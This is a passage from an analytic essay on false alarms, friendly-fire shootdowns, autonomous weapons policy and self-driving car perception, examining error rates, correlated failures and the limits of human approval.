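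In the two American cases, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so people who consulted the working sensors directly had an independent check within minutes. In the Soviet case, the evidence from the sensor was wrong, and the only other sensor would respond much later. Petrov could quickly check the warning only against his idea of what a real attack would look like. This worked because the reflection looked like five launches. If it had looked like two hundred, the same reasoning would have pointed towards an attack.

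No nuclear attack has occurred since warning systems were built, so every alarm of one has been false. The pressure to act early on an alarm is highest when an attack could destroy the weapons needed for a response. Some governments and experts have therefore long asked nuclear states to take weapons off high alert, as Borrie notes. This would leave the sensors unchanged but give people more time to check their alarms.

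Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only this last step. Humans also controlled it in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when the automated steps before it produced false reports. Borrie points out that automation can help with control but can also hide a problem or leave operators less able to correct a small failure before it grows.

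### Two readings of a clean record

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and no country has launched one because of a false alarm. Defenders of the current arrangements take this as evidence that the safeguards work. At a 2012 workshop of scientists and weapon experts, most participants were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing American warheads and worried more about command and security.

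Sagan, the journalist Eric Schlosser and Borrie interpret the same history differently. Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes crashes, fires and dropped weapons in which, he argues, luck helped prevent disaster. Sagan wants people who expect nuclear weapons to be managed safely indefinitely to prove it, rather than cite "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Twenty years after Sagan, Borrie reported that the burden of proof had not shifted.

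The Defense Department lists 32 American nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This record alone is weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure formula, it shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident was below about 9%. Even that bound is too favorable, since many of the accidents involved weapons without their cores. The four crashes described above exposed 15 weapons with sealed cores. Counting each weapon as a separate trial gives an upper bound of 18%, far above Walske's limit of one in a million. This count still overstates the evidence, because weapons in the same crash share its conditions.

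Storage provides far more experience, but the target is also stricter. Suppose the United States has kept an average of 15,000 weapons for 70 years, or about a million weapon-years. With no detonation in that time, the chance that a weapon detonates during a thirty-year lifetime is below about one in 11,000, while the criterion is one in a billion.

Data on nuclear war are even scarcer. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* dates the start of nuclear deterrence to 1955. By the end of 2025, 71 years had passed without a nuclear war, which is compatible with any constant yearly risk up to about 4%. Hellman estimates the risk to be on the order of 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of 71 years without a nuclear war would be about 50%, so the record neither supports nor refutes his estimate.

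He therefore looks for further evidence in near misses, and compares them with Concorde's history. The aircraft had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a burst tire ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before that, Concorde's tires had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. An analyst who studied these failures and punctures could have seen the danger before the fatal accident.

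The comparison is fair but limited. Concorde's engineers could count tire failures and test how fuel burns, while the later steps toward nuclear war are mostly human decisions, and Hellman has to guess their probabilities. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers a 25% chance of its use reasonable, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire. Two people are a very small sample, and a guess of 5% would be as easy to defend. Hellman replies that estimates within a factor of ten or even a hundred are still useful, because a risk of 1% a year would be intolerable and a risk of one in 100 million a year would not.

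Near misses also differ in what they show about the remaining protection. At Goldsboro, that protection was a switch with known weaknesses, so the fact that the bomb did not detonate is poor evidence of good design. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the screens with the original sensors, and this check worked both times, so defenders can reasonably count those alarms as successes. Three serious alarms without a launch are still too few to show that the check is dependable, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 63% per alarm.

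Borrie reproduces a list, compiled by the research institute Chatham House, of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Only three, the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, began with false data from a warning system's own equipment. Most of the others came from escalating conflicts, misunderstandings or misread military activity, which better components would not have prevented.

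Nobody can tell how complete the list is, because nuclear states publish little about their failures. The story of the Soviet submarine came out only in 2002, forty years after the event.

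## Weapons that select targets

The warning systems behind the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could only report an attack, and people decided what to do about it. Some conventional weapons can also fire at what they detect. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, finds an incoming missile with its own radar and can shoot at it without an order, because a missile that skims the waves may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries also have automatic modes. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

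Both kinds of wrong decision occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. In Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi ballistic missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

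The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, and binary arithmetic can only approximate one tenth. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours without a restart, it had reached a third of a second, and the radar was searching for the missile almost 700 meters from the right place. Other Patriot batteries ran the same software, but the designers had expected crews to move and restart them often. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks before the attack. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after it.

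### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry in enough detail to trace each step of the decision to fire.

The battery's radar tracked the Tornado just after it began descending toward its base. The computer compared the flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world, and the descending aircraft met them. The battery crew's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

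The battery then queried the aircraft by radio. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers such queries automatically in several modes. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but it received no answer. The battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not query the aircraft in that mode.

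The crew had about a minute to decide. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defense, so they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The battery's crew did not know that the missing reply was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the Tornado's crew did not know about the fault. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery. This may have kept them from getting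 the Mode 1 codes, and it left them without a wider picture of the airspace.

A power failure in the aircraft's identification device would probably have disabled both identification modes, so the second mode would not have provided redundancy. Loading the Mode 1 codes might therefore not have saved the Tornado, although the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor. It also listed the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planned flight routes. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

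The Army responded by putting launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a deliberate step before a missile could launch. On 2 April, a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile approaching. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the launchers to ready status only as preparation, but the system was set to fire automatically once they were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command later found that the Patriot units had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile.

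John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the Army, wrote that the tactical director either did not know about the automatic engagement or forgot it under pressure. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites his account as a case of a human ratifying a machine's choice. The director did not even ratify the choice. The new safeguard required a human action concerning the state of the launchers, but nobody had to judge whether the track on the screen was an enemy.

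### The Gettysburg, and who made the error

People had a larger part in the decision when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose group had been defending itself against drones and missiles from Yemen. The crew mistook two of the carrier's jets for anti-ship missiles, and the captain ordered them to fire at both. One missile destroyed its target, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed.

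In its investigation, published in December 2025, the Navy judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. It also found problems with the ship's identification equipment, too little training with the rest of the group, and a watch team that did not correct the captain's mistaken understanding of the situation.

| Shootdown | Equipment and software | Operators | Procedures and planning |
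|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria; silent IFF device with no cockpit warning | Fired within a minute instead of waiting | Missing Mode 1 codes; poor communications; training to trust the system |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False ballistic missile track; automatic fire once ready | Ordered launchers to ready without meaning to fire | Standby rule that left automatic fire switched on |
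| F/A-18, 2024 | Troubled identification equipment | Captain chose to fire; team did not correct him | Too little joint training |

All three rows have an entry in every column, so attributing each accident to either "machine" or "human" would be misleading. The software factor listed for the Tornado also resulted from a human decision to use generic criteria instead of ones based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

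### Why the error rate is hard to compute

A Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war and reported in 2005. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. With up to 62 batteries operating, the task force thought they might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

The error rate depends on whether the errors are divided by engagements, sorties or observations. Two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Across 41,000 sorties, the same two losses give a rate of about one in 20,000. Per observation, the rate may be below one in a million. All three rates are correct for the same month, so advocates on either side can quote the one that supports their case.

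A commander deciding whether to switch on automatic fire needs to know the rate per friendly aircraft that comes within range, but nobody published it. Even the rate per sortie is based on only two events, so its 95% interval runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

The count also depends on whether near misses are included. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired a missile at a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the episode would not appear in a table of wrong Patriot engagements. Conditions also shifted from week to week, because the Army changed its procedures after the Tornado was shot down. A rate from 2003 is of little use for assessing the Gettysburg, which used a different system at sea against different threats.

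A missing IFF reply was very weak evidence of an enemy missile because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. If only one friendly sortie in 100 gave no reply, there were about 410 such flights, compared with nine enemy missiles.

### Scharre's argument about consequences

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) focuses on what follows an error more than on how often errors occur. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, defines risk by the probability that people lose control of a weapon and the consequences if they do. A weapon's "damage potential" is his term for the harm it could do while malfunctioning, before a person can intervene. This depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the range, the speed of engagement and the delay before somebody can correct the fault.

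He compares four weapons that attack radars and could share the same sensor and software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that the operator already has in mind. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so a fault in recognizing targets has far more opportunities to cause a wrong attack, but each Harpy can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone had to send each target to an operator for approval, a fault would do about as little damage as it does with the HARM.

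An armed, reusable drone could also start the fighting on its own, because commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis without intending to fire. A Harpy does not create this risk. It cannot come back, so launching one is already a decision to attack.

Scharre's other concern is that identical weapons have identical flaws. His report describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem, and having eight aircraft gave no protection against it. Faults of this type will remain in any large program. By the figures he cites, the most rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the more than 20 million lines written for the F-35 fighter. (Most such errors would never cause harm.)

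He argues that people tend to make different mistakes in the same situation, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. He accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than human-controlled ones, but says they could still be more dangerous because so many could fail together.

### One error, or the same error a thousand times

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 identical drones a day, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking a friendly vehicle. If the errors are independent, the army will lose one vehicle a day on average. It will lose more than ten on about one day in 100 million.

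Now suppose the errors come from a shared fault. On one day in 1,000, an unusual condition, such as a new camouflage pattern on the army's own vehicles, makes every drone choose a friendly target. The average is again one vehicle a day, but the army loses no vehicles on 999 days and 1,000 on the remaining day.

Multiplying probability by consequence gives the same risk in both cases, so Scharre's conclusion holds only if losing 1,000 vehicles at once is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. This is plausible, because an army can replace a vehicle a day, but losing 1,000 in an afternoon might decide a battle, and a burst of mistaken attacks during a crisis might start a war.

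The shared fault is also harder to detect in testing. Independent errors appear within days, and the army can correct them or stop using the drones. With the shared fault, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 days pass without a wrong attack. The army would then record 100,000 successful missions by its 1,000 drones, but these amount to only 100 trials for the shared fault.

A person can limit the damage once something has gone wrong. The table assumes that 20 drones a minute reach their targets.

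| Human role | Attacks begun or proposed before a halt | Wrong proposals that operators accept | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the drones | 1,000 | no approval needed | 1,000 |
| Operators recall the drones after 10 minutes | 200 | no approval needed | 200 |
| Operators approve each attack and call a halt after 10 minutes | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Hurried operators approve each attack and call a halt after 30 minutes | 600 | 80% | 480 |

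Requiring approval also has a benefit that the table omits. An operator who rejects a wrong proposal has found the fault without harming anyone, so careful operators may call a halt much sooner. But hurried approval, in the last row, does worse than no approval with a quick recall. How well human approval protects people depends on how often operators reject wrong proposals and how fast news of the fault spreads, and having a person present does not determine either.

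Patriot's history gives mixed support for the second point. Israeli users noticed the clock drift in 1991, but the correction took two weeks. After the Tornado's loss in 2003, the Army made a change within days, but it did not prevent the next shootdown.

### Does the operator err independently?

Requiring a machine and an operator to agree before a weapon fires is two-out-of-two voting, which trades fewer false actions for more missed ones. The chance of a wrong engagement is:

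(chance that the machine proposes a wrong target) × (chance that the operator accepts a wrong proposal)

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, and an operator judging the same contacts alone would be wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, together they attack a wrong target once in 20,000 proposals. If the operator defers to the machine and accepts half of its wrong proposals, the rate is one in 2,000, only twice as good as the machine by itself.

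Psychologists call this tendency to defer "automation bias". In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about two thirds of the time, although the other instruments contradicted it. The rates would probably differ for trained weapon crews, but the Patriot crews were trained to trust the system, which gives little reason to expect that soldiers would defer less.

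Time pressure makes independent checking harder, but accounts differ on how much time the operator had in the Tornado case. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British inquiry put the time for the decision at about one minute, and its figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had access to witness statements and the aircraft's recorder. If the battery had had a working link, a minute would have been enough to call a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were.

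The source of the operator's information therefore matters at least as much as the time available. The American officers who dismissed the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 could ask the people running the sensors, whereas the Patriot crew had only the symbol that the computer had already assigned. A second opinion adds little if it is based on the same symbol.

Stale data can defeat human review in the same way. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes a missile strike on a school in Iran that killed 175 people, mostly young girls, on the first day of the American campaign in 2026. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the software that helps American forces choose targets, relied on old information. The school had been part of a military compound until 2016 at the latest. Baker's explanation is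 not an official finding, but if he is right, a reviewer who checked the target against the same database would have found a match.

Human operators can also make errors independently of the machine, and these can be worse than the machine's own. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members told the captain it was descending toward the ship.

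Scharre's point about human variety is only partly true, because soldiers share training and rules. Any Patriot crew in Kuwait that followed the same instructions might have fired at the Tornado. An army can issue a new order, good or bad, to all its crews overnight.

### Four answers

Advocates of prohibition can make their case without knowing a weapon's error rate. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. A ship or a radar gives off signals that distinguish it from civilian objects. But a soldier who is surrendering, and whom the law therefore protects, may look almost the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoot and is not protected. In signal detection terms, the evidence overlaps so much that no threshold can reliably separate the two. If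 nobody knows under what conditions a weapon will fail, a commander cannot judge whether an attack with it will be lawful.

This is a strong argument against the two categories the ICRC names, but it does not cover most of the weapons in the record above, since Phalanx and Patriot fire at objects. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector would see no difference from outside.

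ARI would instead have Congress require a human decision, with at least five seconds for an operator to consider each autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond faster would be exempt. The best argument for the proposal is that it makes human approval the default and forces anyone who wants to remove it to explain why. ARI admits that time alone does not guarantee a real decision, but says that training and well-designed displays cannot help an operator who has no time to think.

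The evidence for the five-second minimum is weak. ARI writes that people gain little awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds and keep improving until about seven. One of the two studies it cites measured how long drivers take to understand a traffic scene. The same paper says that operators cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. If so, a five-second minimum would be pointless. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about twelve times that minimum and still fired. The exemption for urgent defense would probably cover Patriot, whose failures are ARI's main historical evidence.

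Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, prefers certification to a ban. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning and that people under fire often have little real control. She would have humans certify in advance that the target is legitimate and that the weapon can identify it better than a person could in similar circumstances. The Tomahawk cruise missile already passes her test against fixed, well-mapped targets, which it can hit from over 1,000 miles away. If it hits the wrong building, it is usually because people chose the wrong one. People made the same kind of mistake in 1999, when faulty maps and a poor review led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

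Cummings thought in 2019 that computer vision was too unreliable to be certified for moving targets. Detectors have improved since, but the best evidence for certifying them would have to come from unfamiliar conditions. She concedes that engineers do not know how to predict when such a system will misidentify something, so her standard in effect bans many weapons until someone learns how to certify them. She also wants manufacturers to lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason to find the faults themselves.

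The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could eventually make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do. A machine has no fear, does not seek revenge, and can wait for a suspected enemy to shoot first because no one dies if the machine is destroyed. Human error has also led to many mistaken attacks. In 1994, for example, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings reports that one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. If a weapon could halve the rate of such mistakes, more people would die if armed forces refused to use it.

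Arkin's claim is about what machines could achieve, and nobody has published a fair comparison of machines and soldiers under combat conditions. An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together, as in the example of the 1,000 drones. A machine that makes half as many errors as soldiers may still be the worse choice if it makes them all on the same day.

### Evidence that would separate them

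Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Testers could replay recorded radar tracks to trained crews, insert wrong classifications and count how many the crews accept. Wrong classifications would have to be rare, or the crews would become more suspicious than they are in service. Suppose one track in 100 carries a wrong classification. To show with 95% confidence that crews accept fewer than 1% of the wrong classifications, testers would need about 300 of them, all rejected by the crews, and therefore about 30,000 tracks.

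If crews rejected nearly all the wrong proposals within a realistic time, the result would support ARI. If they accepted most of them even with a minute to think, requiring a human decision would add little, leaving a choice between certification and prohibition. Giving the same tracks to the machine alone and to crews alone would test Arkin's claim.

Another experiment could measure how a system's errors cluster in unfamiliar conditions. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until the developers added satellite images from there. Running copies of a system in several unfamiliar settings would show whether failures stay scattered or happen all at once. Scattered failures would support certification, while sudden mass failures without warning would support keeping a person in charge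 or banning the weapon.

Results like these would go out of date faster than those for a reactor, because an enemy chooses some of the demands the system must handle. ARI cites a demonstration in which pieces of tape made an image-recognition program read a stop sign as a speed limit. An operational profile from last month's tests does not show what an opponent will do after finding such a trick. Some objections also do not depend on the data. Many supporters of a ban hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it never picks the wrong person.

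### The rules as they stand

Directive 3000.09 aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement". In the definition Scharre quotes, this is the use of force against people or objects that human operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions, which limits what Scharre calls damage potential. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden, large-scale attacks are exempt from this review.

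On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. The order also calls for a yearly review of the directive (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned on 12 June that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

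Congress has considered writing such rules into law, which a president could not change by memorandum. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to the annual defense bill that would turn the 2023 directive into law. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's text would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such records would help supply the numbers missing in the Patriot case if they also counted the occasions when nothing went wrong. The text would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

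Kelly's own bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), goes further on testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision before the military fields it. An independent team would first try to deceive the weapon under realistic conditions. In July, Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would require appropriate human command responsibility for such systems.

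The defense bill was still before Congress in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats, who sponsored most of the June proposals, won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees in January 2027.

International talks move more slowly. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the session of 2–6 March 2026. The United States has long preferred to rely on existing law and its own wording about human judgment. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

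### What the Pentagon can test

The test office that Kelly's bill would put in charge issued a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. It calls for testing the operator and the machine as one system, and for continuing to test as the software changes. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre also works, took a similar view in a March 2025 report on testing military AI. Neither approach guarantees that testing will cover every situation. According to an Air Force study that Scharre quotes, autonomy software has too many possible states to test them all.

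Simulation allows many more trials, but Cummings warns in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* that relying on it alone could lead to catastrophic oversights. She wants governments to build physical test ranges. A simulator contains only the conditions its programmers thought of, and they might well have left out the date line or a bomber whose IFF device has failed.

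In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the test office to 46 staff, about half its previous size. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published on 14 October. The auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, but without monitoring, a shared fault may go unnoticed until it causes a wrong attack.

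Meanwhile, the Pentagon is shortening its approvals for weapons against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Hegseth set a 10-day target for legal reviews and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Weighing delay makes sense because a defense that arrives too late is also a missed action. Hegseth also barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time if the use is the same, but someone has to notice when it has changed, as it had for the Patriot that ran for 100 hours.

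Two days later, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the project will try a way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

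## Self-driving vehicles and learned perception

Self-driving taxis make a decision similar to a weapon's choice of target, but they make it every day in ordinary traffic, whereas nobody can replay a war to measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target. Many times a second, the car's software must decide whether to brake for something ahead. Its errors can be missed actions, such as braking too late for a pedestrian, or false actions, such as braking hard for a shadow. The software usually recognizes pedestrians with a neural network, which developers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of images.

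### Errors without a broken part

The chemical plant's engineers could write a one-line rule to close the valve at 10 bar, but nobody can write such a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that specifying the right output for every input is feasible only for trivial tasks, so training data take the place of a full specification. Even the requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road does not settle who counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden the person may be, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

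Burton adapts the chain from fault to failure to trained neural networks. A network has "insufficiencies", which are gaps in what it has learned, and a gap does no harm until an input exposes it. The camera, computer and code can all be working correctly when this happens. The gap behaves like a systematic fault because the same image produces the same wrong answer every time, in every copy of the network. Developers have no faulty line of code to correct, so they usually retrain the network on more examples, which can also change its answers on other inputs.

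The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for harm from a system that works as built but not well enough (ISO 21448). ISO 21448 requires a numerical limit on the second kind of failure. Burton warns that any measured failure rate is only approximate, because nobody can fully describe the mix of situations on real roads.

An average rate can also hide failures that cluster in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on the roads it was trained for, but 1 in 5 during a type of snowfall absent from its training images. If 0.1% of the pedestrians it encounters are in such snow, the average miss rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.12%. But while the snow falls, every car in the city that uses the network is 200 times as likely to miss a pedestrian.

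In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles per hour struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to catch such errors, was looking at a phone.

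### Why ten frames are not ten chances

A network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one camera frame is more likely to miss them in the next, because the coat, the background and the lighting are the same. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes ten images in a third of a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves less than five meters in that time. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, but the chance of a miss rises to 90% after a miss in the previous frame. The chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten images is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%. If the misses were independent, it would be one in 10 billion.

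Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, suggest as a rule of thumb that images taken less than a meter apart are probably highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten meters. A car approaching a pedestrian from 40 meters away at 50 km/h takes about 86 images, but by this rule only about four of them may be nearly independent of each other.

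The same problem arises when engineers try to turn a safety target into a requirement for the network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis allows at most two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If p is the chance of a miss in each image and misses are independent, then:

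chance of missing the sign = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives about 0.00005. On this calculation, the system can meet its limit of one missed sign in 5,000 even if the network misses one image in ten.

The table keeps the average at 10% and changes only how the misses are spread.

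| How the misses occur | Signs missed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 | one quarter |
| Independently, but at a rate of 60% in the 1% of approaches with poor visibility | 0.0067 | 33 times |
| In blocks of four images, each block all detected or all missed | 0.028 | 140 times |
| In all 12 images or none | 0.1 | 500 times |

A network could meet the 10% requirement in every row, but the system meets its safety target only in the first. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He uses the formula only to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished system on realistically correlated images. This defense is fair as long as they also test the whole system against its limit. His claim that meeting the per-image requirement satisfies that limit "by construction" holds only if misses are independent.

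The difference also affects how much testing is enough. In Pai's example, estimating the network's error rate takes about 26,400 independent images. At 12 images per approach, that many images would cover only 2,200 approaches. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the system misses no more than one sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 separate approaches, all successful.

### Adding networks and sensors

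A second network helps less than independence would suggest. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different designs and separate training data, and still found a correlation of nearly 0.60 between their errors. For two networks with error rate p and correlation ρ:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two networks are each wrong 1% of the time and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.60, both are wrong about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. These networks classified small pictures of characters and objects, so the correlation may not apply to road scenes, though Nagao and Machida's detectors also shared errors in simulated traffic. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made each network less accurate.

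Using different types of sensor is more promising. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for separate sensors, the correlation fell further, though not to zero. In a car, darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses, and radar works in fog too thick for either. Different sensors can therefore keep supplying information when one type fails, but the software may not use it correctly, as the Tempe crash showed.

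### A simple monitor that can brake

Lui Sha's Simplex design pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a much simpler one that engineers can. The complex controller normally drives, and the simple one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe condition. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for cars called Perception Simplex. Its monitor looks for obstacles using lidar and geometry, without a learned model. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

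y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The distance at which detection is certain determines how fast the car may go. For example, if the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle 40 meters away, takes half a second to react and can brake at 6 meters per second squared, the car can stop in time from about 69 km/h. Below that speed, the monitor prevents a collision even if the network misses the obstacle. This arrangement resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pair of channels, one complex and one simple enough that it might have no faults.

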